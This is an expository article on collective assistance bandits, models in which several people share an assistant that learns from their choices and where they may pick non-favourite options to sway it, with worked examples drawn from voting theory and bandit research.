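# Collective assistance bandits: how people distort their choices to sway a shared assistant

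## One assistant, several people, and choices read as evidence

A collective assistance bandit is a mathematical model of an assistant that several people share. The people choose repeatedly from the same short list of options while the assistant watches, and afterwards the assistant chooses from that list for everyone. It sees what people pick but not how much they enjoy it. People who know this may pick something other than their favourite to influence its later choices. The model comes from research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems act on what people want, and it draws heavily on voting theory. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) introduced it in July in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* as the "multi-principal bandit apprentice", where a principal is someone on whose behalf an assistant acts. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) developed the idea further that December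 in a second paper, also titled *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*. The name "collective assistance bandit" is descriptive and does not come from either group.

Suppose that Ada, Ben and Cleo share a flat with a kitchen speaker that offers jazz, news and pop. For the first month they take turns picking the station, ten evenings each. After that, the speaker picks by a crude rule. It counts the station each flatmate chose most often as that person's vote and plays the station with the most votes, or pop, the factory setting, if there is a tie. The table shows how much each flatmate values an evening of each station. The speaker has no access to these numbers.

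| | Jazz | News | Pop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Ben | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Cleo | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Sum | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

If all three pick their favourites, the votes split evenly and the speaker plays pop from then on. This suits Cleo, but pop is Ada's least favourite station. Ada can prevent this by picking news on enough of her turns, so that news wins by two votes to one.

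Something fairly close to this has happened in real homes. The Nest thermostat, on sale since 2011, builds a heating schedule from the temperatures people set. Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, interviewed 23 users in 19 American households. One man who lived with two other people wondered how several people's adjustments would affect the schedule. Another thought his family set the temperature needlessly high or low, and he entered the schedule by hand because he did not want the device to learn from them. A third limited himself to three adjustments a day after deciding that the thermostat simply memorised them. These users had noticed that the device treated their choices as evidence, and they changed their behaviour accordingly, though managing what a device learns from falls short of sitting in a cold room to mislead it. The sample was also small, affluent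 and fond of gadgets.

The word "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", a nickname for the slot machine. *Modeling Human Decision-making in Generalized Gaussian Multi-armed Bandits* (2013) reviews the standard problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms after the machine's lever. In the flat, the arms are the stations. The player wants to collect as much reward as possible without knowing in advance which arm is best. Regret is how much less reward the player gets than they would by always pulling the best arm. If the best arm gives 0.9 on average and the player spends ten rounds on one that gives 0.6, the regret is 3.

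### The assistance game

The model also builds on the assistance game, in which a person and an assistant receive the same reward. Only the person knows what the reward depends on, so the assistant has to infer it from the person's behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the standard formulation. Inverse reinforcement learning is the older technique of inferring a person's goals from their behaviour. A robot that used it alone and copied a coffee drinker's goals would try to get coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot's goal is always to maximise the person's reward.

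Because the two players receive the same reward, neither can gain by misleading the other. The shared reward also gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, even though teaching and learning are not explicit goals.

Teaching can mean giving up a little reward. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, while a robot watches. After this learning phase comes a deployment phase, in which the robot works alone and makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Let a paperclip be worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ, and suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are slightly better. A person who considers only their own two items makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that the person prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot makes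 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 in the learning phase and gains 4.1 in the deployment phase. In the best joint strategy, the person makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55. At the lower limit, making only staples, 92 in total, is worth 92(1 − θ), which equals the 51 from making 51 of each.

From here on, an honest choice means pulling an arm that gives the chooser the highest immediate reward, and a distorted choice means pulling a worse arm to change what the assistant infers and does. So the person who makes one of each at θ = 0.49 has distorted a choice, but nobody is worse off, because with one person distortion is just a good way to teach the assistant.

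*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the one-person game is difficult mainly because each action both earns reward and carries information, even when the players' interests coincide completely. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a robot that helps a person build one of two block shapes and assumes the person places blocks without considering what it will infer. If it starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, it can finish that shape whatever the person does. A robot that expects the person to choose with its inferences in mind avoids this failure. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for the building game Minecraft that isn't told which of more than 10^400 possible houses its partner has in mind. With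 its help, a simulated partner needed 158 actions, compared with 200 alone, and more of the house got built.

### Several people with different rewards

In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested that a robot might serve a group whose members have competing objectives. They said this problem would resemble mechanism design, the branch of economics that constructs rules for people who pursue their own interests. Fickinger and colleagues took up the group setting in 2020.

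With several people, the assistant needs a way to combine their interests. The usual target is social welfare, the sum of everyone's true rewards from the assistant's action. Using the average instead would rank the arms the same way. Other targets are possible, such as the reward of the worst-off person, but both 2020 papers build their main analysis on the sum. In the flat, pop has the highest sum, 1.4, of which Ada receives 0.1.

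That gap between the sum and each person's share stops the assistance game from being cooperative. The speaker still gives Ada's row as much weight as anyone's, and she still benefits when it has some information about her preferences. But she doesn't benefit from accurate inference when it leads the speaker to play pop. If the flatmates all liked the same station best, the conflict would disappear and the game would be cooperative again in practice.

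Designers of language-model systems now face the same arrangement. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) studies a single agent that serves several users, each with their own utility function, private information and level of authority. It tests whether the agent obeys explicit rules of precedence and access, and leaves to future work the general question of how to weigh users' preferences against one another.

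### The model, element by element

There are N people and M arms. Each arm gives each person a fixed reward between 0 and 1. Each person knows their own rewards from the start, so when Ada picks a station, only the speaker learns anything. In an ordinary bandit, rewards are random, and the player pulls arms partly to learn how large they tend to be.

In each round the assistant either pulls an arm itself or lets one of the people pull one. When a person pulls, the assistant sees which arm they chose but not the reward. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had studied a similar set-up with one person in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), where the robot also sees the person's choice but not the reward.

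The assistant tries to minimise regret, which now means the social welfare lost by not pulling the best arm for the group in every round. Taking over early can reduce this loss, because people who choose for themselves may not choose the arm that is best for the group. During the flatmates' month of honest turns, ten evenings of jazz and ten of news left the three of them with 12 units less summed reward than pop every evening would have. But if the assistant takes over after only a few turns, it may commit everyone to a bad arm. In their analysis of strategic behaviour, Fickinger and colleagues fix the timing by splitting the rounds into a learning phase, in which people do all the pulling, and a deployment phase, in which the assistant commits to one arm.

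The model also assumes that each person's rewards add up to 1, which removes differences in intensity between people. Suppose that on some common scale Ada's evenings of jazz, news and pop were really worth 50, 40 and 10, Ben's 1, 5 and 4, and Cleo's 1, 0 and 9. In the totals, jazz comes first with 52 and pop last with 23. Dividing each row by its total gives the earlier table, where pop comes first and Ada's greater stake no longer counts. The proportions within each row stay the same, so the model still reflects that Cleo cares about almost nothing except pop while Ada is nearly indifferent between jazz and news.

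Voting theorists call this the unit-sum assumption. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023) points out that adding up unit-sum utilities amounts to normalising unrestricted utilities and then adding them. The assumption remains standard, and *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (2026) adopts it with a reference to the literature. Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, observes that papers tend to defend it by citing earlier papers or by giving a reason or two. The bandit setting provides another fairly good reason. If all of Ada's rewards were multiplied by ten, her best arm and her trade-offs between the two phases would stay the same, so an assistant that sees only choices could not detect her intensity even if the model allowed for it. But "social welfare" then gives everyone equal weight, so a rule can score well on it and still serve people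 badly if they have more at stake than others.

### Words, actions and the price of a distorted choice

The speaker could have asked the flatmates what they like. Ada could then have answered "news" without having to listen to it. A classic theorem by Allan Gibbard shows that when people can give any answer without having to act on it, there are very few rules that nobody can manipulate to their advantage. Fickinger and colleagues contrast announcing a preference in this way with demonstrating it, which would require Ada to sit through the news.

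An assistant can also learn more from people's choices than from their words, even when they are honest. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people choose between pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. An agent that saw a person's 13 past choices predicted 74% of their new ones, against 71% for an agent that had the written instructions, and two past choices were enough to match the instructions. The participants' bonus could depend on the agent's picks, so they wanted it to understand them. The experiment measures how well people can express their tastes, but it doesn't test what they do when they want the agent to misjudge them.

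In that case, what matters is how much a person loses by taking the action. The December 2020 paper describes this loss as a natural cost of lying and illustrates it with Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016. Tay learned from the messages people sent it, and within a day pranksters had trained it to make racist remarks. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where sending such messages would have had consequences for them. The example blurs the line between speech and action a little, because people write messages from both kinds of account and only the consequences differ.

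Four quantities describe the price in the bandit. Each person makes m pulls in the learning phase, and the assistant then acts for K rounds. The gap, Δ, is the difference between a person's best reward and their next-best reward, so it is the least that one distorted pull can cost. Ada's gap is 0.1 and Cleo's is 0.8. The stake weight, β, says how much the chooser's own reward from the learning phase counts relative to the reward from the assistant's action. A person's payoff is then

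β × (average reward from their own pulls) + (reward from the assistant's arm).

When all rounds count equally, β = m/K. Someone who cares less about later rounds than earlier ones has a higher β.

The formula leaves out what Ada hears on Ben's and Cleo's evenings. The July paper by Fickinger and colleagues counts every pull towards everyone's utility, as if they all heard it on a kitchen speaker. The December paper counts only a person's own demonstration, as if each person wore headphones. This difference does not affect Ada's decision as long as the others do not react to her picks, because their evenings then add the same amount whatever she does.

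The two papers also use conflicting notation. From here on, β always means the stake weight and Δ always means the gap.

| Quantity | Symbol from here on | July 2020 | December 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake weight | β | α/(1 − α), where α is the learning phase's share of the total weight | β |
| Gap | Δ | Δ with a star and the person's index | γ |
| How reliably people pick their best arm | none | β | none |
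| Share of a person's pulls that are honest | none | γ | none |

Ada can now work out whether to distort her choices. To make news her most frequent choice, she has to pick it on six of her ten turns, which loses her 6 × 0.1 = 0.6. In return, the speaker plays news instead of pop, which is worth 0.3 more to her every evening. If the speaker will be choosing for 30 evenings (β = 1/3), she gains 9, far more than she loses. If it will choose for only one evening (β = 10), she gains just 0.3, so she does better to listen to jazz on all ten turns. The number of evenings also matters to her flatmates, because each evening of news instead of pop gains Ben 0.1 without his doing anything and loses Cleo 0.9.

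## What honest choices reveal, with one person and with several

Ada can gain by picking news because the speaker treats her picks as honest. How sensible this is depends on how much an honest pick reveals. With one person, it usually reveals enough, even if that person is still learning what they like.

### One person who is still learning

In the one-person bandit that Chan and colleagues studied, each arm gives a random reward, and the person learns how good the arms are only by trying them. In every round the person suggests an arm. The assistant then plays that arm or a different one, and the person receives the reward. The assistant chooses using only the person's suggestions and its own past plays.

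The easy case is a person who already knows the best arm and suggests it more often than any other, with random slips. The assistant can play the arm that the person has suggested most often. A worse arm may lead early on, but the chance of this falls exponentially as suggestions accumulate, so the expected total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the game lasts. If the person suggests the best arm with probability p and a worse arm with probability q, and the worse arm's average reward is lower by d, that arm adds at most d/(√p − √q)² to the total. With d = 0.3, p = 0.6 and q = 0.4, the limit is about 15. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, it is 0.75. An ordinary bandit player has to find the best arm from the rewards, so their regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

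The same rule can fail if the person is learning. Suppose jazz reliably gives a listener 0.5, while an unfamiliar station gives 1 on 80% of evenings and 0 on the rest. She tries the new station first and gets 0, so she suggests jazz next. If the assistant breaks ties in favour of the latest suggestion, it plays jazz too. Jazz then keeps the better average, so she keeps suggesting it and the assistant keeps playing it. This happens one time in five, and the pair then loses 0.3 per evening on average, forever. Chan and colleagues proved that this can happen to any assistant that follows the most frequent suggestion of a greedy learner, someone who always suggests the arm with the best record so far.

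The assistant can fix this by exploring on the person's behalf. It tries every arm occasionally, less and less often but without ever stopping, and otherwise plays the arm the person has suggested most often. As long as the person suggests the arm with the best record more often than any other, the average regret per round then falls to zero.

People who follow a cruder policy than greedy learners can be easier to help. One such policy is win-stay-lose-shift. In a game where every reward is 0 or 1, the person suggests the last arm again if it gave a 1 and switches to a random other arm if it gave a 0. Alone, they leave even an excellent arm every time it gives a 0, so their regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. But the assistant can infer the last reward exactly from each suggestion, so it can run the best available bandit algorithm as if it saw the rewards itself. Chan and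 colleagues proved that the pair can match the lowest regret that any player could achieve. Departing from the greedy choice after one bad result, which is a mistake for someone acting alone, therefore benefits both the person and an assistant that understands the policy.

In any such partnership, if the assistant plays a wrong arm with probability at most f, the person's suggestions must carry at least (1 − f) log₂ M − 1 bits of information about which of the M arms is best. With four arms and an error rate of 10%, the minimum is 0.8 bits.

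Chan and colleagues tested these results on simulated people, who played 50 rounds with four arms. They trained a neural network to assist each kind of person, and trained another on the false assumption that the person already knew the best arm and sometimes chose a different one by mistake. The table shows how much total reward each assistant added or lost compared with leaving the person alone.

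| How the simulated person chooses | Assistant with the right model | Assistant that assumes a knowledgeable person |
|---|---|---|
| Best record so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each arm with the current probability that it is best (Thompson sampling) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Noisy preference for arms that might plausibly be good (upper credible limit) | +2.43 | +1.28 |
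| Near-optimal play (Gittins index) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Win-stay-lose-shift gained the most from help, with a regret of 3.5 compared with 3.2 for the best unassisted player. The small loss in the last row comes from imperfect training, since an assistant could always have copied a near-optimal person's suggestions. The results in the right-hand column are more worrying, because a designer will rarely know how a real person learns, and the false assumption led to worse results for four of the five. Across a dozen policies, regret with assistance tended to be lower when a person's first five choices carried more information about the best arm (a correlation of −0.82).

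The set-up favors win-stay-lose-shift in one respect, because a bad suggestion does no harm if the assistant overrides it. Chan and colleagues also tried a version in which the assistant either plays an arm itself or lets the person play one, so that every choice it sees takes effect. Assistance still reduced the regret of win-stay-lose-shift, but the person had less reason to choose arms purely to inform the assistant. The trained assistant tended to play all the arms first so that the person could learn, then watched the person choose, and finally took over. The collective assistance bandit resembles this version, since the assistant learns only from pulls whose results somebody actually receives.

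### Agreeing on what a choice means

Win-stay-lose-shift helps only if the assistant knows the person is using it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues examined how two players can reach this kind of shared understanding just by playing. In their version of the assistance game, the person's preference may change every round, and the assistant sees the reward after responding to the person's action. The benchmark is the best joint plan in hindsight, where a plan is a fixed rule for how the person acts on each preference and how the assistant responds to each action.

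They gave efficient learning algorithms for both players. Over T rounds, the pair earns at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the benchmark, minus a shortfall that grows roughly like T^(3/4). The average shortfall per round therefore halves with sixteen times as many rounds. If the two agree beforehand on a code the person can use to announce a new plan, the shortfall grows roughly like √T, and the average halves with only four times as many rounds.

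No efficient algorithm can guarantee more than that 63% unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. This is because a person with k possible actions can prompt at most k different responses, and each response suits only some preferences. Choosing the k responses that together suit the most preferences is the maximum coverage problem, which is hard even to approximate more closely than 63%. The guarantees also assume that the preferences don't react to how the pair plays. If they do, then in some games with three preferences and two actions the pair must lose at least a sixth of a unit per round compared with the hindsight plan.

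A single person in the bandit avoids most of this trouble. Their rewards stay the same and they choose from the same arms as the assistant, so just by pulling their favourite arm, they show the assistant which one to pull.

One person's honest choices tell the assistant little beyond which arm is best. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers an observer who tries to infer the rewards by watching a learner, assuming only that the learner's average regret shrinks to zero. An observer who copies the learner's previous action will do almost as well as the learner, with at most 1 unit of extra regret in total. But no method can reliably recover the rewards of the other arms. The proof uses the example of someone who pulls the first of three arms every time. This would make equal sense whether the arms' rewards were (1, 0, 0) or (1/3,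 1/3, 1/3), so any estimate must be far from at least one of these possibilities. An assistant helping only one person can tolerate that uncertainty, because it only needs to know which arm is best.

### Several honest people

Fickinger and colleagues showed in their July 2020 paper that the uncertainty becomes harmful as soon as there is a second person. They considered people who choose honestly except for occasional slips, and proved two theorems about the limiting case in which the slips disappear. With one person, the regret is zero, because the person always pulls the best arm in the learning phase and the assistant then commits to it. With several people, the regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds for some rewards.

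In their December paper, Fickinger and colleagues showed the problem with a two-person example. Suppose the people are Dana and Emil, and the arms are the settings of an office thermostat.

| | Cool | Mild | Warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Emil | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Sum | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Mild is the best arm for Dana and Emil as a pair, but it is neither person's favourite. If both are honest, Dana always picks cool and Emil always picks warm, so the assistant never sees anyone choose mild, however long it watches. Whichever favourite it commits to, average welfare is 0.3 a round instead of the 0.4 that mild would give. Over 1,000 rounds, the pair loses 100 units of average welfare.

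The assistant cannot tell from honest choices whether mild is a good compromise. In a second office, one person's rewards are (1, 0, 0) and the other's are (0, 0, 1). Honest people there behave exactly like Dana and Emil, but nobody gets anything from mild, and average welfare is 0.5 under either of the other settings. Because the assistant sees the same choices in both offices, it must do the same in both. If it spends a fraction q of all rounds on mild, it loses 0.1(1 − q) a round in the first office and 0.5q in the second. The larger of these losses is smallest when q = 1/6, which makes both equal to 1/12. So every assistant loses at least 1/12 of a unit per round in one office or the other, however it interprets honest, error-free choices.

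The loss can also be much larger than in the thermostat example. For example, ten people might each have a different favourite worth slightly more than 0.5 to them, and all share a second choice worth slightly less than 0.5. The shared arm has a total value close to 5, while each favourite has a total only slightly above 0.5. People who pulled honestly would never reveal the shared arm, but an assistant that could get their full rankings would at least learn that everybody puts it second.

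### Mistakes as evidence

The second theorem depends on people making no mistakes, and the assistant can learn more when they make some. In the version with slips, the probability that a person pulls an arm is proportional to e to the power (reliability × reward), where a higher reliability means fewer mistakes. At a reliability of 5, Dana picks cool about 70.5% of the time, mild 25.9% and warm 3.5%, so the assistant can now also infer her reward for mild, the middle arm. The natural logarithm of 70.5/25.9 is 1, and dividing by 5 gives 0.2, the difference between her rewards for cool and mild. The same calculation gives 0.6 for the difference between cool and warm. Since her rewards add up to 1, they must be 0.6 for cool, 0.4 for mild and 0 for warm.

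Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a general version of this for people who are still learning. If a learner makes mistakes in this graded way and their estimates converge on the true rewards fast enough, an observer can recover all the rewards from how often the learner chooses each arm. The observer's average error shrinks over time.

A person's reward for an arm equals the logarithm of how often they pick it, divided by their reliability, plus a constant. So if everyone in a group is equally reliable, the arm with the highest total reward is the one with the highest product of everyone's choice frequencies. The product is 0.259 × 0.259, or about 0.067, for mild, and 0.705 × 0.035, or about 0.025, for both cool and warm. The assistant doesn't need to know how reliable people are, provided they are all alike. If they aren't, the rule gives more weight to people who make fewer mistakes, and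 it selects cool if Dana is more than twice as reliable as Emil. The rule would also be easy to cheat, because a person can reduce an arm's product to zero by never picking it.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that informative mistakes are fairly common. They simulated people with various biases in small random decision problems and gave the observer a correct model of each bias. With enough data, every type of bias except one could, at some strength, make a person's rewards easier to infer than perfect rationality did. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned far ahead merged in much the same way however much they cared about speed. Short-sighted drivers who cared a lot about speed went off the road to overtake, which revealed their preference. The benefit disappeared when the observer had the wrong model. Treating a systematically biased person as someone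 who makes random slips could be worse than ignoring their behaviour.

Graded slips are useful because people make them more often when the alternative is nearly as good. A person who instead picks an arm by rolling a die one time in ten reveals nothing on those occasions. Because of this difference, the usefulness of graded slips is consistent with the 2019 experiments, in which people who chose less randomly were generally easier to help.

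Even graded slips are informative only if they happen often enough to notice. At a reliability of 20, Dana picks cool 98.2% of the time, so there is an 83% chance that ten pulls will all be cool. Dana would pick warm about once in 166,000 pulls.

A person who is exploring gives an observer another source of evidence, since they try arms they will later abandon. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) showed that an observer can use this phase to estimate the true rewards, but that accuracy depends on how much the person explores. The error for an arm is at least of the order of one divided by the square root of the number of times the person pulls it. Good learners quickly give up on bad arms, so the number of pulls of a bad arm grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Halving the minimum error for a bad arm requires quadrupling that logarithm,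 for example by going from a thousand rounds to a trillion.

*Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) tries to recover something easier, namely how much better the learner currently believes one arm to be than another, whether or not that belief is correct. This works while the learner is still undecided. Once the learner has settled on an arm, very different beliefs about the other arms produce nearly identical behaviour, and in the simulations the share of rounds that revealed anything fell towards zero. Dana and Emil have nothing to explore, so they are settled from the start.

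### Two people who know how the assistant counts

Dana and Emil could deliberately reveal the compromise by picking mild. Suppose they know that the assistant uses plurality, the kitchen speaker's rule of playing the arm with the most votes, but breaks ties at random. Suppose also that they care only about the deployment phase (β = 0). The table gives their expected rewards per round, with Dana's first.

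| | Emil votes for warm | Emil votes for mild |
|---|---|---|
| Dana votes for cool | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.2 |
| Dana votes for mild | 0.2, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.4 |

If both vote for their favourites, each has an even chance of getting 0.6 or nothing, so each gets 0.3 on average. If both vote for mild, each gets 0.4 for certain. But if Dana votes for mild and Emil votes for warm, the two options tie, and Dana gets 0.2 on average while Emil gets 0.5.

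Whatever Emil does, Dana is better off by 0.1 if she votes for cool, and voting for warm would be worse for her than either alternative. Emil's position is the mirror image. Both therefore vote honestly and get 0.3, although both could have had 0.4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory of two people who each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. Contrary to what one might expect in a problem about manipulation, voting honestly is selfish here and distorting the vote would help the group.

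With two voters, plurality with random tie-breaks amounts to tossing a coin to decide whose vote counts. Half the time Dana's vote determines the temperature, so she does best to vote for cool, her favorite. The other half of the time her vote has no effect. The rule is therefore strategyproof, meaning that voting honestly is at least as good for each person as any alternative, whatever the other does. But it still gives the pair the wrong temperature. If Dana switched to mild, she would lose 0.1 a round and Emil would gain 0.2, but the rule gives her no incentive to switch.

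Compromising also brings a loss during the learning phase. If Dana and Emil each have ten pulls, Dana must use six on mild to change her vote, which loses her 6 × 0.2 = 1.2. In the December version of the model, where people's pulls affect only themselves, a joint compromise leaves both better off only if the deployment phase, when the assistant chooses, lasts more than 12 rounds. In the July version they sit in the same room throughout, so Dana also gains 2.4 from Emil's six mild pulls, and the compromise benefits both however short the deployment phase is. In either version, each would do even better if only the other compromised.

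## Three people and three arms: when choosing the second-best arm pays

With random tie-breaks, Dana and Emil could never gain by voting for anything but their favourites, but in a group of three, somebody sometimes can. In a new group, Ann, Ben (not the flatmate) and Cy each pull one of three arms once. The assistant then spends K rounds playing the arm with the most pulls, settling any tie at random. Ann's rewards are 0.5 for arm 1, 0.4 for arm 2 and 0.1 for arm 3, the same as Ada's for jazz, news and pop. Ben pulls arm 2 and Cy pulls arm 3.

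If Ann is honest and pulls arm 1, all three arms tie and she can expect (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1)/3 = 1/3 in each deployment round. If she pulls arm 2 instead, it wins by two pulls to one and she can expect 0.4. Distorting her choice loses her 0.1 once but gains her about 0.067 per deployment round, so she benefits overall if the number of deployment rounds, K, exceeds 1.5. She should be honest if there is only one, but distorting leaves her 0.033 ahead over two rounds and 1.9 ahead over thirty.

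### The one situation in which it helps

Ann's gain depends on Ben and Cy pulling the two arms that are not her favourite. The table also shows what she gets per deployment round in every other case.

| What Ben and Cy pull | Ann pulls arm 1 | Ann pulls arm 2 | Ann pulls arm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both the same arm | That arm wins | That arm wins | That arm wins |
| One arm 1, the other arm 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1/3 (tie) |
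| One arm 1, the other arm 3 | 0.5 | 1/3 (tie) | 0.1 |
| One arm 2, the other arm 3 | 1/3 (tie) | 0.4 | 0.1 |

If Ben and Cy agree, Ann's pull makes no difference to the assistant. If only one of them pulls arm 1, Ann gets her favourite by pulling honestly and can't do better. She can gain from pulling a different arm only in the last row. Even there she should never pull arm 3, because the worst of three rewards that add up to 1 cannot be more than 1/3.

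Ann therefore needs some idea of what the others will do. Suppose she is sure that Cy will pull arm 3 but unsure about Ben. If Ben pulls arm 2, distorting gains her 0.067 a round. If Ben pulls arm 1, distorting turns a win for her favourite into a three-way tie and loses her 0.167 a round. She should distort only if Ben is more than two and a half times as likely to pull arm 2 as arm 1, however long the deployment phase is. If she has no idea what either Ben or Cy will do, and treats every arm as equally likely, distorting loses her 0.044 a round on average.

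### What it does to everyone else

Ann's distortion can help or hurt the group, depending on how Ben and Cy feel about arm 2. In the two groups below, Ben and Cy pull honestly.

| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, in both groups | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Ben, first group | 0.35 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Cy, first group | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| **Sum, first group** | 1.05 | 0.8 | 1.15 |
| Ben, second group | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
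| Cy, second group | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| **Sum, second group** | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.7 |

Ann distorts her choices in the same way and for the same reason in both groups. In the first group, this lowers social welfare from 1.0 to 0.8 a round, when the best arm would have given 1.15. Ann and Ben each gain 0.067, and Cy loses 0.333. In the second group, it raises welfare from 1.0 to 1.6, the highest possible, and all three people gain.

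Each person's rewards add up to 1, so a random choice among the three arms is worth 1/3 to each of them, and honest welfare is 1.0 in both groups. Ann's distortion helps the group whenever the three people's rewards from arm 2 total more than 1. Ann values arm 2 at more than 1/3, or she would not have switched, and Ben values it at 1/3 or more because it is his favourite. Her distortion can therefore do harm only if Cy values arm 2 at less than 1/3. The harm is less than 1/3 per round, while the benefit can come close to 1.

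This lopsidedness makes the distortion beneficial on average, at least if nothing is known about people's tastes. Suppose every combination of rewards is equally likely, the three people have different favourites, the deployment phase is long, and Ann can gain by joining Ben. Then her distortion raises welfare about 83% of the time, and the average change is a gain of 7/36 (about 0.19) per round.

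Kavner and Xia (2021), in *Strategic Behavior is Bliss*, found a similar pattern in larger groups. In their model, people start with honest votes and then take turns switching to whichever vote gets them the best winner at that moment. If every ranking of the options is equally likely, the final winner gives higher total welfare on average than the honest winner. The improvement comes from near-ties between two options, where supporters of the other options end up deciding between those two and the one that more people prefer wins. In the worst case, however, switching lowers total welfare, and the possible loss grows in proportion to the number of people.

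The average can also turn negative if tastes are lopsided. Kavner and Xia (2024), in *Average-Case Analysis of Iterative Voting*, considered a population with two equally large blocs. One ranks the options 1, 2, 3 and the other ranks them 2, 3, 1, while everyone else likes option 3 best and is evenly split on the other two. For large groups with an even number of voters, strategic voting lowers average welfare if each bloc makes up more than 40% of the population, and raises it if each makes up less. With an odd number of voters it raises welfare in either case, so one extra voter can reverse the result, which makes it a poor basis for general conclusions about strategic voting.

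In the first group, Ben may also be tempted to choose his second-best arm. That is arm 1, which gives him 0.35, slightly more than the 1/3 he expects from a tie. He therefore gains by joining Ann if the deployment phase lasts more than three rounds. If he does and Ann stays honest, arm 1 wins and welfare rises to 1.05. Each would rather the other switched. If both switch at once, Ann pulls arm 2 and Ben pulls arm 1, so the tie returns, and Ann has given up 0.1 and Ben 0.05 with no gain.

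### What share of people could gain

Ann's rewards were chosen to make distortion pay, so she may be unusual. Fickinger and colleagues call a person's rewards manipulable if, for some combination of the others' choices, a distorted choice beats every honest one. With three people and three arms, these are the rewards of a person who would distort in the last row of the table above.

Let r₁, r₂ and r₃ be the person's rewards in descending order. Pulling the second-best arm gains r₂ − 1/3 in deployment and costs r₁ − r₂ in the learning phase, where the stake weight β multiplies it. So distortion pays when

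r₂ − 1/3 > β(r₁ − r₂).

For Ann, this is 0.067 > 0.1β, or β < 2/3. When each person pulls once, β = 1/K, so this is equivalent to K > 1.5.

One person's possible rewards fill a triangle. At each corner one arm gives 1 and the others give nothing, and at the centre each arm gives 1/3. Lines from the corners through the centre cut the triangle into six equal pieces, one for each ranking of the arms. The pieces are mirror images, so it is enough to work with Ann's, a smaller triangle with corners at (1, 0, 0), the midpoint (1/2, 1/2, 0) and the centre.

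The people who are exactly indifferent about distorting lie on a straight line. It passes through the centre, where there is nothing to gain and nothing to lose. It also crosses the side of the triangle on which the worst arm gives nothing. There r₁ = 1 − r₂, so the crossing is at

r₂ = (1 + 3β) / (3(1 + 2β)).

Everyone between this line and the midpoint gains by distorting. They form a thin triangle with its tip at the centre, and its share of the whole piece equals its share of the side opposite the centre. That side runs from r₂ = 0 to r₂ = 1/2, so the share is 1 − 2r₂. Substituting the crossing point gives

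manipulable share = 1 / (3(1 + 2β)).

| Deployment rounds per pull | β | Manipulable share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11.1% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 16.7% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 27.8% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 32.7% |
| Pulls cost nothing | 0 | 33.3% |

The formula agrees with Proposition 4 of the December 2020 paper, in which Fickinger and colleagues give 1/3 for β = 0 and 1/9 for β = 1, but not with part of Theorem 8 in their July paper. That theorem compares announcing a preference with demonstrating it when the learning and deployment phases are equally long. It correctly states that anyone who could gain by a distorted demonstration could also gain by a distorted announcement, since what a person loses by distorting a demonstration can only reduce the share of manipulable rewards. It also states that 1/9 of rewards are manipulable by announcing but not by demonstrating. By the figures above, that share is 1/3 −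 1/9 = 2/9, and 1/9 is the share manipulable by demonstrating. A difference of 1/9 would require β = 1/4, which does not fit equal phases. The July wording is probably a slip.

The row for β = 0.01 matters more to anyone designing an assistant. Fickinger and colleagues present the fall from 1/3 to 1/9 as a sign that meaningful demonstrations can greatly reduce manipulation. At β = 1, though, the assistant acts only as many times as each person has demonstrated, and few people would bother to train an assistant for that. If it acts a hundred times for each pull, the reward lost by pulling the wrong arm removes only 2% of the manipulable cases. Getting the share of manipulable cases down to 1% would take a β of about 16, or sixteen pulls from each person for every round in which the assistant acts. No finite β brings the share to zero, because some people are almost indifferent between their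 two best arms. General thresholds for honesty therefore have to exclude these people.

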